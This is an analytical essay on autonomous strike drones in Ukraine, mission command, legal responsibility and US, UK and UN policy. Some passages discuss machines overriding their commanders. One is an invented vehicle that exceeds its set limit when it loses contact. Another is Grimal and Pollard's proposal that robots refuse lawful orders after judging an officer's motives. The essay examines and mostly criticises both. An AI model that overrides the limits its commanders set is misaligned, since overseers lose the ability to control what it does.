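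NPR didn't explain its statement, but several things probably account for the difference. McAuliffe writes that no reliable figures exist, but that drones with these autonomous features seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have used. NPR was describing civilians who feel hunted by drones on the way to the shops or to school, and pilots fly most of the drones that chase people. Neither government has confirmed the two best-known cases, so a cautious reporter might have left them out.

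The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* covers the first three months of 2026 but repeats an older CSIS conclusion that full autonomy didn't exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. That conclusion came from research on Ukraine's own systems, done before the Zaporizhzhia attack. In its 2026 paper, CSIS first writes that nobody has fielded a drone that handles everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though the V2U comes closest, but later writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems".

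Much of the disagreement is over what "autonomous" means. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, because an operator will still guide the drone to the right area, where it would search for and identify the target by itself. If the drone also attacked the target by itself, the Pentagon would call it autonomous, however carefully the operator had chosen the area. People who reserve the term for a machine that plans the whole mission could say that humans remain in control of the same flight.

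NPR's description is right for the ordinary drone in Ukraine, but not for all of them if Beskrestnov's account of the V2U is correct, because nobody can remotely control an aircraft that has no link. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN and also from November, is more careful. It reports as fact that Russian weapons can lock on to targets automatically and keep going after losing contact, but it attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some search for and choose their own targets.

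### Small areas and narrow profiles

If the accounts are accurate, the order at Bakhmut limited the attack only by area, while the Zaporizhzhia drone was limited to both a small area and a narrow target profile. Those limits did not protect the people at the petrol station, because the area was a place where civilians gather and the profile described an object that burns. Such limits make an attack more predictable, but they cannot make it lawful if the choice of target is unlawful. None of the accounts mentions a rule like the abort criteria in the river order, so the drone apparently had nothing to make it turn away when people were near.

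A profile also describes only the target and leaves out obstacles in the drone's path. The Zaporizhzhia drone could have recognised a propane tank perfectly and still hit the building in front of it. Besides recognition, planners need to test whether the drone can reach the target without hitting something else, and what it does when it can't.

Transport vehicles in Ukraine are especially hard to write a target profile for. Both armies rely heavily on civilian vehicles, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, so a soldier's pickup and a farmer's may be the same model.

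In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), Nick Brown of Janes describes Ukraine's Hornet, a drone trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. He says Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. Recent attacks have hit supply vehicles. Brown's description doesn't make clear whether an operator approves the targets. If none does, the Hornet would be a far larger case than ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, and it would be searching a wide area for the objects that software is most likely to confuse. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has separately acknowledged tests in Crimea of drones that select targets independently, and Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

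### Why nobody can calculate an error rate

An error rate can't be calculated for these drones because neither the number of attacks nor the number of wrong ones is available. If three different quadcopters near Bakhmut hit the two soldiers and the truck, seven of the ten remain unexplained. Those seven may all have hit Russian positions, or all have hit empty ground or something worse, so the share of wrong attacks could be anywhere from zero to 70 percent. It is also unclear what would count as a wrong attack under an order to destroy everything.

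Ten attacks would in any case be too few to show that the error rate is low. Even if none of the ten involved a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The Russian drones have flown more often, but nobody outside the Russian forces knows how often. Euromaidan Press reports up to ten Molniyas of all kinds a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, while Beskrestnov told NV that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 a month across the front. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither separates the AI version from the ordinary one. The known incidents are also a skewed sample. Three deaths at a petrol station bring police, reporters and forensic experts, but a drone that mistakes a shed for a truck and explodes in a field may go unrecorded. A drone that circles over a bus and correctly doesn't attack is even less likely to be recorded.

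Recovering the drones helps only a little. According to Beskrestnov, the AI Molniya that Ukraine shot down in July had a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened its top cover. A drone without a link also sends no video back, so even the unit that launched it may not know what it hit. That unit could find out by having a piloted drone film the area before, during and after each attack. Near Bakhmut, going by the published accounts, the piloted drones came only afterwards.

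## Is a drone under orders like a soldier under an officer?

A unit that launches a drone without a communications link may never learn what it hit, but an officer who sends a patrol across a river at night can't watch it either. She tells the sergeant the patrol's purpose, area, time limit and permitted targets, and he decides the rest without asking her to approve each shot. If she gives an unlawful order, she is responsible for it even if she was ten kilometres away when he carried it out. Armies have worked like this for generations, and hardly anyone calls it a loss of human control. A drone's mission order specifies the same four things, and the drone may follow it more exactly than a tired, frightened patrol would.

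Comparing a drone to a soldier under an officer is useful for writing the drone's orders. The comparison is much less useful when those orders turn out to be wrong, and it is misleading about who has committed a crime if civilians die.

### From Prussian officers to software

The officer in this example is practising mission command, which means that she states the intent and the limits, and her subordinate chooses the method. *Meaningful Human Command: Towards a New Model for Military Human-Robot Interaction* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics, of the Prussian army some 150 years ago. Orders often travelled by horse, so a battalion commander who waited for new ones could easily act too late. The commander of a drone is in much the same position when jamming disrupts communication.

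Mission command has been official US Army doctrine since 2003, according to the Croatian military scholar Viher (2020). NATO has also adopted it, but Western armies differ considerably in how they apply it.

Petraeus and Flanagan think commanding machines broadly resembles delegating to trusted subordinates, except that software acts much faster and may be out of contact, so its commander has to plan more rigorously. They want armed forces to teach leaders to command "programmed, software-defined subordinates" and to promote officers who are good at it. Those officers would have to program the systems themselves or direct people who can, and would treat software engineers and data scientists as essential staff.

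That exception is large. Their list of things to plan requires the commander to specify what the system should do in conditions she didn't anticipate. She can rely on a sergeant to work out from her intent what she would have wanted. She can give a drone a general fallback, such as flying home, but she can't write a specific instruction for a situation she hasn't thought of.

### Which principles can a drone meet?

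Adam Ropelewski, writing in the Modern War Institute's *The Modern War Journal* (2026), lists the seven principles of mission command in US doctrine: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. He writes that together they let subordinates act decisively when orders are incomplete or late. He proposes using AI to support human leaders who work this way, not to replace them.

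Bunker (2020) argues in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* that the doctrine of mission command is meant only for people commanding people. Machines don't feel fear or camaraderie, he writes, and don't understand honour or self-sacrifice. The Association of the US Army, which published the paper, quotes him in its summary as saying that "no military theorists imagined armed robot systems". He calls for a full review of how such systems would fit the doctrine.

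In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the same month, US Air Force major Michael (2020) calls the seven principles "a wise approach" for employing autonomous weapons. This conflicts with Bunker's position less than it appears to, because Michael uses the principles to guide the commander, who remains the ultimate decision-maker, while Bunker asks whether a machine can take the subordinate's place.

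Bunker assessed each principle, and Hepworth and colleagues later revised most of his assessments upwards. The last column applies each principle to the radar-hunting drone at the river.

| Principle | Bunker, as Viher reports | Hepworth and colleagues | The drone at the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed | Yes, in conditions that testers have covered |
| Mutual trust | No | No | The commander can rely on it, but it can't trust her |
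| Shared understanding | Logical, but not moral | Yes, in a functional sense | It stores the limits without the reasons for them |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes | Only what planners turned into limits |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes | Yes, where its sensors can check the entry |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within bounds | In its route, search and choice among radars |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate a risk, but the commander accepts it |

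Everyone agrees that trust between a person and a drone can't be mutual. Hepworth and colleagues think it is enough for the person to have confidence in the drone, and there is some evidence that people can acquire this confidence. Michael cites a survey of soldiers who direct air strikes. They considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Familiarity can also make people confident in an unreliable machine. It also matters that a drone can't distrust its orders. A sergeant who distrusts an order will probably ask questions about it, and the officer may learn from them that something is wrong.

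Bunker's partial verdict on shared understanding seems closer to the evidence. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its objectives and its limits. But they acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has defined, formalised or measured the machine's understanding. Without a definition or a measure, it is hard to see how a machine could be shown to meet this requirement.

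Both papers overstate machines' ability to meet the principle on risk when they argue that software can do so by estimating probabilities and comparing outcomes. An officer who accepts a risk also decides that the purpose is worth it and is prepared to answer for the result. The drone can calculate a 10 percent chance of hitting the wrong object, but a person has to decide whether protecting the helicopters justifies that risk.

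Part of Bunker's case is out of date. In support of it, Viher points out that computers had beaten people only in well-defined settings such as chess, go and poker. Language models can now follow open-ended instructions and discuss the purpose of an order, so the gap between people and machines in understanding intent has narrowed. The objection about morality and emotion doesn't depend on Viher's evidence from games. The strike drones that investigators have taken apart in Ukraine appear to use software that recognises objects, rather than software that can discuss an order.

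### A vehicle that exceeds its limit

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They define control as a relationship in which a person directly oversees a system and can intervene. This is impossible when an enemy jams the link and slow even when the link works. Under meaningful human command, the machine acts on its own within the bounds of the commander's intent. Devitt introduced the phrase earlier for her advance control directives, but Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command.

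In an invented example, a soldier lies unconscious after an attack and needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep helicopters away. The commander gives a spoken order to an uncrewed ground vehicle, whose software offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. She picks the partly covered route and gives concealment priority over speed. If leaving that route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time, the vehicle must notify her and recommend what to do. Before the vehicle sets off, its software repeats the main points of the order back to her.

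On the way, dust could reveal the vehicle, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, much like what we would expect from a human driver. It was probably the right choice for this mission. If the journey takes an hour, the limit allows three extra minutes and the detour adds just over four. Waiting at the tree for permission could easily have delayed the wounded soldier by more than that.

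The story is weak evidence about machines. The vehicle understands its commander because the people who invented it wrote it that way. They say plainly that it is fictional, but they use the story to revise Bunker's verdicts.

The same logic would be more dangerous in an armed drone. The vehicle's software relaxed a limit because it had lost contact. At the river, the drone needs an operator's approval to fire within two kilometres of the village. If the link failed there, similar software might calculate that saving the helicopters mattered more than the missing approval, and fire at a radar beside a house. The commander could have stopped the ambulance halfway round its detour, but reviewing a missile strike afterwards would not help the people in the house.

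The 5 percent limit was also badly written. It covered only deviations from the route, so the slowdown for dust didn't count, and ten more slowdowns wouldn't have either. If the delays add up, the vehicle arrived 9 to 10 percent late. A human driver would probably have realised that his officer cared about the total time, whatever caused the delay.

A safer rule for armed drones would let the software use the commander's intent only as a reason to do less. If the drone received word that the helicopters had cancelled their flight, it could stop hunting radars even though its attack window was still open. It could never attack outside its limits, even if an attack seemed to serve the commander's intent. An enemy might fake the cancellation and leave the helicopters exposed, but a commander can plan for that risk more easily than for software that decides which of her limits still apply.

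Hepworth and colleagues go further, proposing to give robots the equivalent of a rank to show what each is suited to do, and to let one machine divide up its mission and delegate the parts to others. A rank might help soldiers see quickly what a machine may do, but it could also encourage them to treat it as a comrade. Delegation between machines is riskier because the commander may never see the orders the last machine receives. At the least, each machine should pass on the commander's limits unchanged or make them stricter.

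### Seeing that an order is wrong

People sometimes have to disobey an order to achieve its purpose. After the naval battle of Dogger Bank in 1915, Britain's First Sea Lord, Jacky Fisher, complained angrily about one of his captains and wrote that "any fool can obey an order". The drone on the river road destroyed the tank. A sergeant in its position with an anti-tank missile might have known without being told that his own side's column had to leave by that road. He would then have waited, because a burning tank would block it.

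A soldier might also notice when the enemy wants him to shoot. Viher gives the example of a losing side that provokes its opponent into killing civilians, so that people who had stayed passive join the fight against the attacker. He thinks such deaths are quite likely when fully autonomous systems act at great speed. A soldier who knows the area might wonder why the enemy has parked a lone radar truck outside a school, but software that only checks the truck against a target profile will find a good match and miss the possible trap.

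Real soldiers often fall short of this standard. They misread their officer's purpose, or are too frightened to think about it, and some carry out orders they know to be criminal. A drone that holds its fire whenever a bus is too close may do better than a bad soldier. But the commander can't count on the drone to correct a mistake in her order, and mission command assumes that subordinates sometimes will.

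### Should a robot be able to refuse?

The law expects a soldier to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Countries differ on how far the right to refuse extends. Grimal and Pollard write in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that American soldiers may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, whereas German practice requires an order to respect human dignity and be of "use for service".

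Grimal and Pollard propose that future robots should be able to refuse orders too. The robot would run several independent checks, each with a single task. It would keep reassessing the target and the expected harm to civilians, and would look for signs that the person giving the order was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. It should reject even a lawful order if the order showed human error. Grimal and Pollard call these checks "robot rules of engagement" and apply them to the most extreme case, a robot that refuses to launch a nuclear weapon. They think the duty to take precautions will eventually oblige commanders to use such systems and respect their refusals.

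A drone whose rule-checker stops it from firing near a hospital is already refusing in a limited sense, and the same check could reject an order to attack the hospital itself. This could be valuable if the check could block the commander's orders as well as help her carry them out. A government that orders troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who are willing to do it, and obedient drones would remove that need. But the government's own engineers would write the refusal rules, and it could tell them to delete one. Refusal is therefore more likely to help against a reckless officer who can't change the software than against a criminal government.

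The proposal to reject lawful orders is harder to defend. An officer may be furious with the enemy and still be right that a radar threatens her helicopters. Software that tried to detect revenge in her order would have to judge her state of mind, and it could stop a justified attack if it misjudged her. Grimal and Pollard compare their idea to the system that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft. They acknowledge in a footnote that a malfunction in such a system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet.

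They also assume that future robots will have enough decision-making ability to count, on the face of it, as conscious. A checker that compares coordinates with a list doesn't need consciousness, so this part of the proposal could work without it. A soldier who refuses on grounds of conscience, by contrast, risks punishment because he thinks the order is wrong, and his refusal may lead others to reconsider. If a drone's software blocks a shot, an officer may just report a fault.

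A soldier may hold back from killing civilians because he knows a court martial could send him to prison. An army can ground or scrap a drone, but the threat of this won't change how the drone behaves beforehand. The threat of punishment therefore has to apply to the people who design, test and launch it.

### Can a commander be guilty of a drone's crime?

Treating a drone as a soldier causes the most trouble in court. Under the rule of superior responsibility, a commander can be held criminally responsible for crimes her subordinates commit, even if she didn't order them. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, she is responsible if she knew, or had information that should have led her to conclude, that someone under her command was committing or was about to commit a breach, and she didn't do everything feasible to prevent or punish it.

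This rule depends on a subordinate's crime, and a drone can't commit one, because criminal law applies to persons and war crimes generally require some degree of intent or knowledge. If the drone destroys a farm trailer because its software mistook a water tank for a radar, there is no subordinate's crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish. Comparing the drone to a soldier could even help the commander's defence. She might argue that her orders were lawful and that the drone disobeyed them, as a rogue sergeant might.

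A court should instead examine her own decision to use the weapon. It should ask whether she launched it at civilians or expected it to cause excessive harm, and whether she sent it into fog knowing that its camera software failed in fog. The drone's earlier mistakes also matter. After the first trailer, she might honestly say that she had no reason to expect the mistake, but if she launches the same software over the same farms a week later, she is knowingly taking a risk.

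The law is less settled on how much a commander must have known. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who carelessly skips a check may therefore face military discipline without being guilty of a war crime. Her state can owe compensation for violations by its forces even if no court convicts anyone.

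Superior responsibility still covers the people around the drone. If an officer deliberately loads a market as the target, he commits the crime, and his commander may share the guilt if she finds out and does nothing.

A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional forum, shows how the two questions can get mixed up. In the article, an Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an allied country's AI system, with a confidence of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. She has never met the allied analysts behind the target intelligence and can't fully audit the model. The article relies on Articles 86 and 87 as the legal basis for sharing accountability, but those analysts belong to another army, and the software isn't anyone's subordinate in law. If the recommendation was an honest mistake, the main legal question is whether she took feasible precautions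 before authorising the strike.

The article's proposals would help answer that question. It recommends keeping a record of every such strike that names the model, its confidence, any doubts about the training data and what people did to verify the target. It ends by advising commanders that they can say no. In this example, the officer most needs to be able to refuse, and she would be refusing a machine's recommendation.

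### Is there a responsibility gap?

*Killer Robots*, a 2007 article by Sparrow, gives the best-known version of the argument that nobody may deserve the blame for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. If such a weapon kills people it shouldn't have, one could blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. But the programmer may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, the commander couldn't predict or control the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

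Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's deployment, so a chain of responsibility always exists. This is true, and it refutes the idea that a drone simply acts on its own, but it doesn't show that anyone in the chain did wrong. The engineer may have tested carefully, the intelligence officer may have reported accurately and the commander may have set sensible limits, and the drone could still hit a family's car. Hepworth and colleagues also suggest holding the whole military unit to account, which might produce a thorough inquiry but could equally let each member blame the others.

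A better reply is that a commander can be responsible for a risk without foreseeing the particular accident. With the strict recognition setting described earlier, about one identification in ten was wrong. If mistakes are independent, a drone that makes two attacks has a 19 percent chance of at least one wrong attack (1 − 0.9²). A brigade commander who launches it once may reasonably hope that both attacks will be correct. But a headquarters that approves the same template for 50 such missions, or 100 attacks, should expect about ten wrong ones and can't treat each as a surprise. On this view, much of the responsibility belongs with the people who can see the total, who are often more senior than the officer who signs an order for one night.

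Human soldiers can also leave gaps in responsibility. After the Black Hawk shootdown over Iraq in 1994, the military tried one officer, an air controller, and a court martial acquitted him. If it is acceptable to send pilots into combat knowing that some deaths will leave such gaps, a possible gap can't by itself rule out drones. This is a fair reply, but autonomous weapons could make such cases much more common, and an army chooses whether to buy them.

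An army could also close the gap by naming an officer in advance who will answer for whatever the drone does. It makes sense to hold that officer responsible for explaining the strike, compensating the victims and correcting the fault. But it would be unjust to imprison the officer if they had no way to know about the fault and no real power to refuse the mission. So Sparrow is right that sometimes nobody may be criminally guilty. His conclusion that nobody may use the weapon doesn't follow as easily, because the people who authorised it can still owe the victims an explanation and redress.

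### A munition, a minefield or a dog?

For assigning guilt, a drone is better compared to a munition than to a soldier. After an artillery strike, investigators ask who fired the shell, at what, and what that person knew about where it might land. The same questions apply to a drone, and they make testing important, because its commander needs to know how often it hits the wrong target, just as gunners have to know how widely their shells scatter. But the comparison can make the commander's decision look more specific than it was, because a gunner chooses the place she shells, while the drone's commander has chosen only a hundred square kilometres to search and a description of the target.

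In one respect, a drone is more like a minefield than a soldier. The people who lay mines leave before anyone knows what will set them off, and the mines stay dangerous after the reasons for laying them have gone. The main treaty on mines therefore requires armies to record where they put them and to clear them once active hostilities end. Drone commanders need similar precautions, such as setting an expiry time for each mission and recording every search area. A drone can be safer than a mine if it can recognise a bus and hold its fire, or fly home when its time window closes. It can also be more dangerous, because it goes looking for people instead of staying where it was put.

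A trained dog also searches, and it has learned its behaviour from examples, so its handler may know that it usually finds explosives without knowing exactly what it responds to. Handlers therefore test the dog repeatedly, use it only for tasks it has trained for and keep it close. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a dog known to be dangerous must pay for the harm it does even if they were careful. That rule might be a reasonable model for compensating people whom drones injure by mistake.

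The dog is also the comparison most likely to make soldiers sentimental. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training made it favour familiar data. The soldiers could easily think it had bonded with him, like the platoon's dog, and if so they might trust it more because of a fault.

Individual dogs and soldiers also differ from one another in a way that copies of a program don't. If one dog in a kennel reacts to the wrong smell, the others probably won't, but a software update that makes one drone mistake water tanks for radars is likely to cause the same mistake in every drone that has it, at around the same time.

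## What do governments allow?

One software update can give every drone of a type the same fault, so governments have good reason to check the type before any commander launches one. Of the countries discussed here, the United States has the most detailed public rules for these checks. American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, contrary to many news reports. Directive 3000.09 mainly governs how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves such weapons. It gives much less guidance to the commander at the river, who already has an approved drone and must decide how to use it.

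### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012. In *NOTEWORTHY*, a commentary for CNAS, Scharre (2023) points out that the 2023 revision kept this phrase and that it has been central to the American position at the UN.

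The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In its 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States called the term flexible, because no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. Some flexibility is sensible, since a gun that shoots down rockets over a base doesn't need the same supervision as a drone over a village. But a term this flexible gives officials little reason to reject a weapon, because they can nearly always argue that the level of human judgement suits the weapon's purpose.

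The sentence also governs how a weapon is designed, not how people use it. A weapon with a clear screen and a working veto complies even if its commander never looks at the screen. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, though nearly all of these duties would bind them anyway.

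The directive's other requirements are easier to check. Trained operators must be able to see which actions they perform and which the system performs, and they need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Scharre notes that the 2012 text required these measures to "ensure" that the weapon worked as expected, whereas the 2023 text requires them to "provide sufficient confidence". He calls this a softer requirement, but it is also more realistic, since no test can guarantee how recognition software will behave in unfamiliar conditions. The Pentagon's research office must set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and the directive's policy section gives no figure for either.

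The 2023 text also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This is hard to achieve with a drone that has lost its link, because the drone would have to deactivate itself, and it could do so only if its own software detected the problem.

### Time, area and what happens at the limit

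The 2012 directive required a time limit on engagements but not a geographic one. Since 2023, testing and training have had to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the timeframe and area that the commander and operator intend, and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

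This clause is the closest the directive comes to requiring a mission order like the one at the river, but it sets no maximum timeframe or area. A commander who intended a drone to search a whole province for a month would have specified both. The clause therefore wouldn't exclude searches as wide as those that worried Pentagon leaders about LOCAAS in the 1990s.

The clause requires only that the weapon end the engagement. It doesn't support Deveraux's stricter reading, under which a weapon that can't reach an operator must return to base or self-destruct. Suppose the drone at the river is tracking a radar, and at 05:00 the radar drives out of the square. With no link, the drone has to break off. Under the directive it could then spend the last ten minutes looking for another radar inside the square, but on Deveraux's reading it would have to fly home or destroy itself. Commanders could still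 adopt his version as a rule, and it would be a clear fallback plan and, in many places, a safer one.

### Senior review and its exemptions

In the United States, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

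The 2023 text made clear that a weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the countermeasures expected from the enemy take it substantially outside what officials approved. If engineers added supply trucks to the radar-hunting drone's target library, the drone would almost certainly need another review. A routine software update might not require one, and somebody in the Pentagon has to decide when a change is substantial. The directive also provides for monitoring weapons in service so that officials can order more tests when a weapon's design or surroundings change.

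Four kinds of weapon don't need the senior review, although the rest of the directive still applies to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles, when attacks are very fast or very numerous;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects;
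- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jamming.

The 2012 version exempted a weapon defending a base only if it stood near the people it protected, who could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that condition. It also added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which Scharre notes applies even when the attack is neither fast nor large. Without senior review, a unit could therefore protect an uncrewed supply truck with a gun that fires on approaching vehicles under human supervision, even if a person would have time to check each vehicle.

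The defensive exemptions can also put people at risk, even though they cover only attacks on objects. A pickup counts as an object under this rule, and an attack on it may kill everyone inside. The law of war still applies to that attack, but the three officials would not have examined the weapon beforehand.

None of the exemptions covers the drone at the river, because it searches for radars instead of defending a particular base or vehicle. The three officials would examine the type of drone and its intended uses, but they wouldn't see the order that the brigade commander signs at 04:10. Deveraux wants to fill this gap with rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. He would put one organisation in charge, possibly the Army's centre for artillery or its centre for aviation, and give trained staff a formal skill qualification.

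Deveraux describes the 2023 changes as minor adjustments, while Scharre calls the rule on modified weapons "particularly consequential". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the changes matter a good deal to someone buying a weapon but give a brigade staff very little guidance on where to send it.

### Congress and the dispute with Anthropic

Deveraux still treated the Pentagon's 2023 directive as current policy in January 2026. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update, but the 2023 rules apply until the Pentagon replaces them. It can do that without a vote in Congress because a directive is an internal order, not a statute.

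Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report to it. The defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to report any change to its directive on autonomous weapons within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on which of these weapons it has approved and deployed. These provisions do not limit targets, time or area. An advocacy group proposed the five-second minimum for human decisions.

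In early 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier can also set limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, but didn't rule them out permanently. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they didn't want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces act within the law. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued.

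The Pentagon can relax its own directive. If it did, a contract that allows "every lawful use" would also allow the newly permitted weapons, while a restriction like those in Anthropic's terms would remain in force. But that restriction would bind only the one supplier's products, and a drone doesn't need a large language model to choose a target. The AI Molniya drones in Ukraine reportedly use a small recognition program that anyone can download. The court case concerns the government's treatment of a supplier, so the dispute did not settle which autonomous weapons the United States may build or how a commander may use them.

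### Britain

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the 2022 Ministry of Defence paper that set out this policy, explains that the involvement could be live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack. The order at the river could satisfy the policy if officials thought its limits suited a square with a village and a hospital in it. As with the American "appropriate", the outcome depends on who judges the context.

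The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June, doesn't permit attacks without individual approval in either its section on autonomy or its chapter on AI, though it is sometimes taken as a sign that this policy has loosened. The plan commits more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. That includes £220 million for Project NYX, which should deliver up to 24 "armed autonomous drones" by 2030 to operate alongside Apache attack helicopters, and at least £210 million for long-range drones and munitions that don't return. The plan also uses "autonomous" for aircraft that fly themselves, so the word alone doesn't imply permission to attack without approval. A NYX drone that navigates by itself and waits for an Apache crew to choose the target would be semi-autonomous in American terms.

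The plan does strongly emphasize speed. Project ASGARD, which links the army's sensors to its weapons, is meant to shorten the time that British forces in Estonia need to detect a target, decide and strike. A new AI taskforce, whose work will include swarms, has "permissions and operating freedoms" to keep pace with the technology. If each stage of an attack gets faster, the person who approves it will have less time to decide, even if the formal policy on human involvement stays the same.

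The rules that would answer these questions have not yet been written. The plan promises "clear policy frameworks" on dependable AI and its responsible use, and it tasks a new centre for uncrewed systems with establishing a route through regulation. New ministers will have to write the rules, or at least approve them. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, reports that Wes Streeting has since replaced Dan Jarvis, who signed the plan's foreword, as defence secretary, and that Andy Burnham has replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister.

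One minister had already suggested going further. According to *UK needs autonomous killer weapons* (2026), an article that an anonymous blog reposted, Al Carns said Britain must prepare for the possibility of "taking the human out of the loop" because its adversaries wouldn't hesitate to do so. The repost is weak evidence of his exact words, and a minister's warning doesn't change the policy. His argument also leaves open which decisions Britain would hand to machines. An enemy's use of autonomous drones may be a good reason to let interceptors fire automatically, but it is a weaker reason to let British drones hunt trucks on a road that civilians use.

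### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China listed five features of the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons it would ban: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any stage of their task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of conditions and targets, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to qualify, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want. It would not cover the drone at the river, which attacks only two types of radar. It probably would not cover the drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia either, because people had reportedly trained it to look for particular objects.

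The same paper describes acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. The drone at the river doesn't meet that condition once jamming cuts its link. It would fall between the two categories, and the paper doesn't say what should happen to such weapons.

Russia has argued in the talks that the existing law of war is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep control of its weapons. Its papers list limits on targets, time and area among the possible methods, so its stated objection is mainly to an outside body making such limits compulsory. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the V2U and the Molniya, Russia is also using weapons that a strict treaty might ban, which gives it a practical reason to oppose one. Israel, a pioneer of radar-hunting drones, has also said that existing law is sufficient.

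Ukraine's position is less clear. It reportedly bans fully autonomous targeting in the final stage, but this is hard to reconcile with the account of the Bakhmut attack and the acknowledged tests in Crimea. While at war, the government may be reluctant to clarify a rule that its own units seem to be pushing against.

### A large majority and a consensus rule

In October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on draft resolution L.37, which calls for negotiations on new rules for autonomous weapons. Rahel Hassen of the Institute for Security Studies, writing on allAfrica, reports that 163 states voted for it, five voted against it and nine abstained. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

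About 92 percent of the states that voted or abstained supported the resolution, but a General Assembly resolution can't create a treaty. It called for negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members meet in Geneva to restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Several of the states that opposed the resolution already make or use these weapons, and many of its supporters are unlikely to build them soon.

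The opponents don't all want the same thing. The United States has argued in its UN papers that judgement before launch can satisfy existing law and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. A broad ban might then leave a commander with artillery instead of a weapon that is better at distinguishing military targets from civilians. This is a serious argument against a badly written ban, but a weaker one against a treaty that limits how long and over what area a weapon can operate, since the Pentagon already requires such limits of itself.

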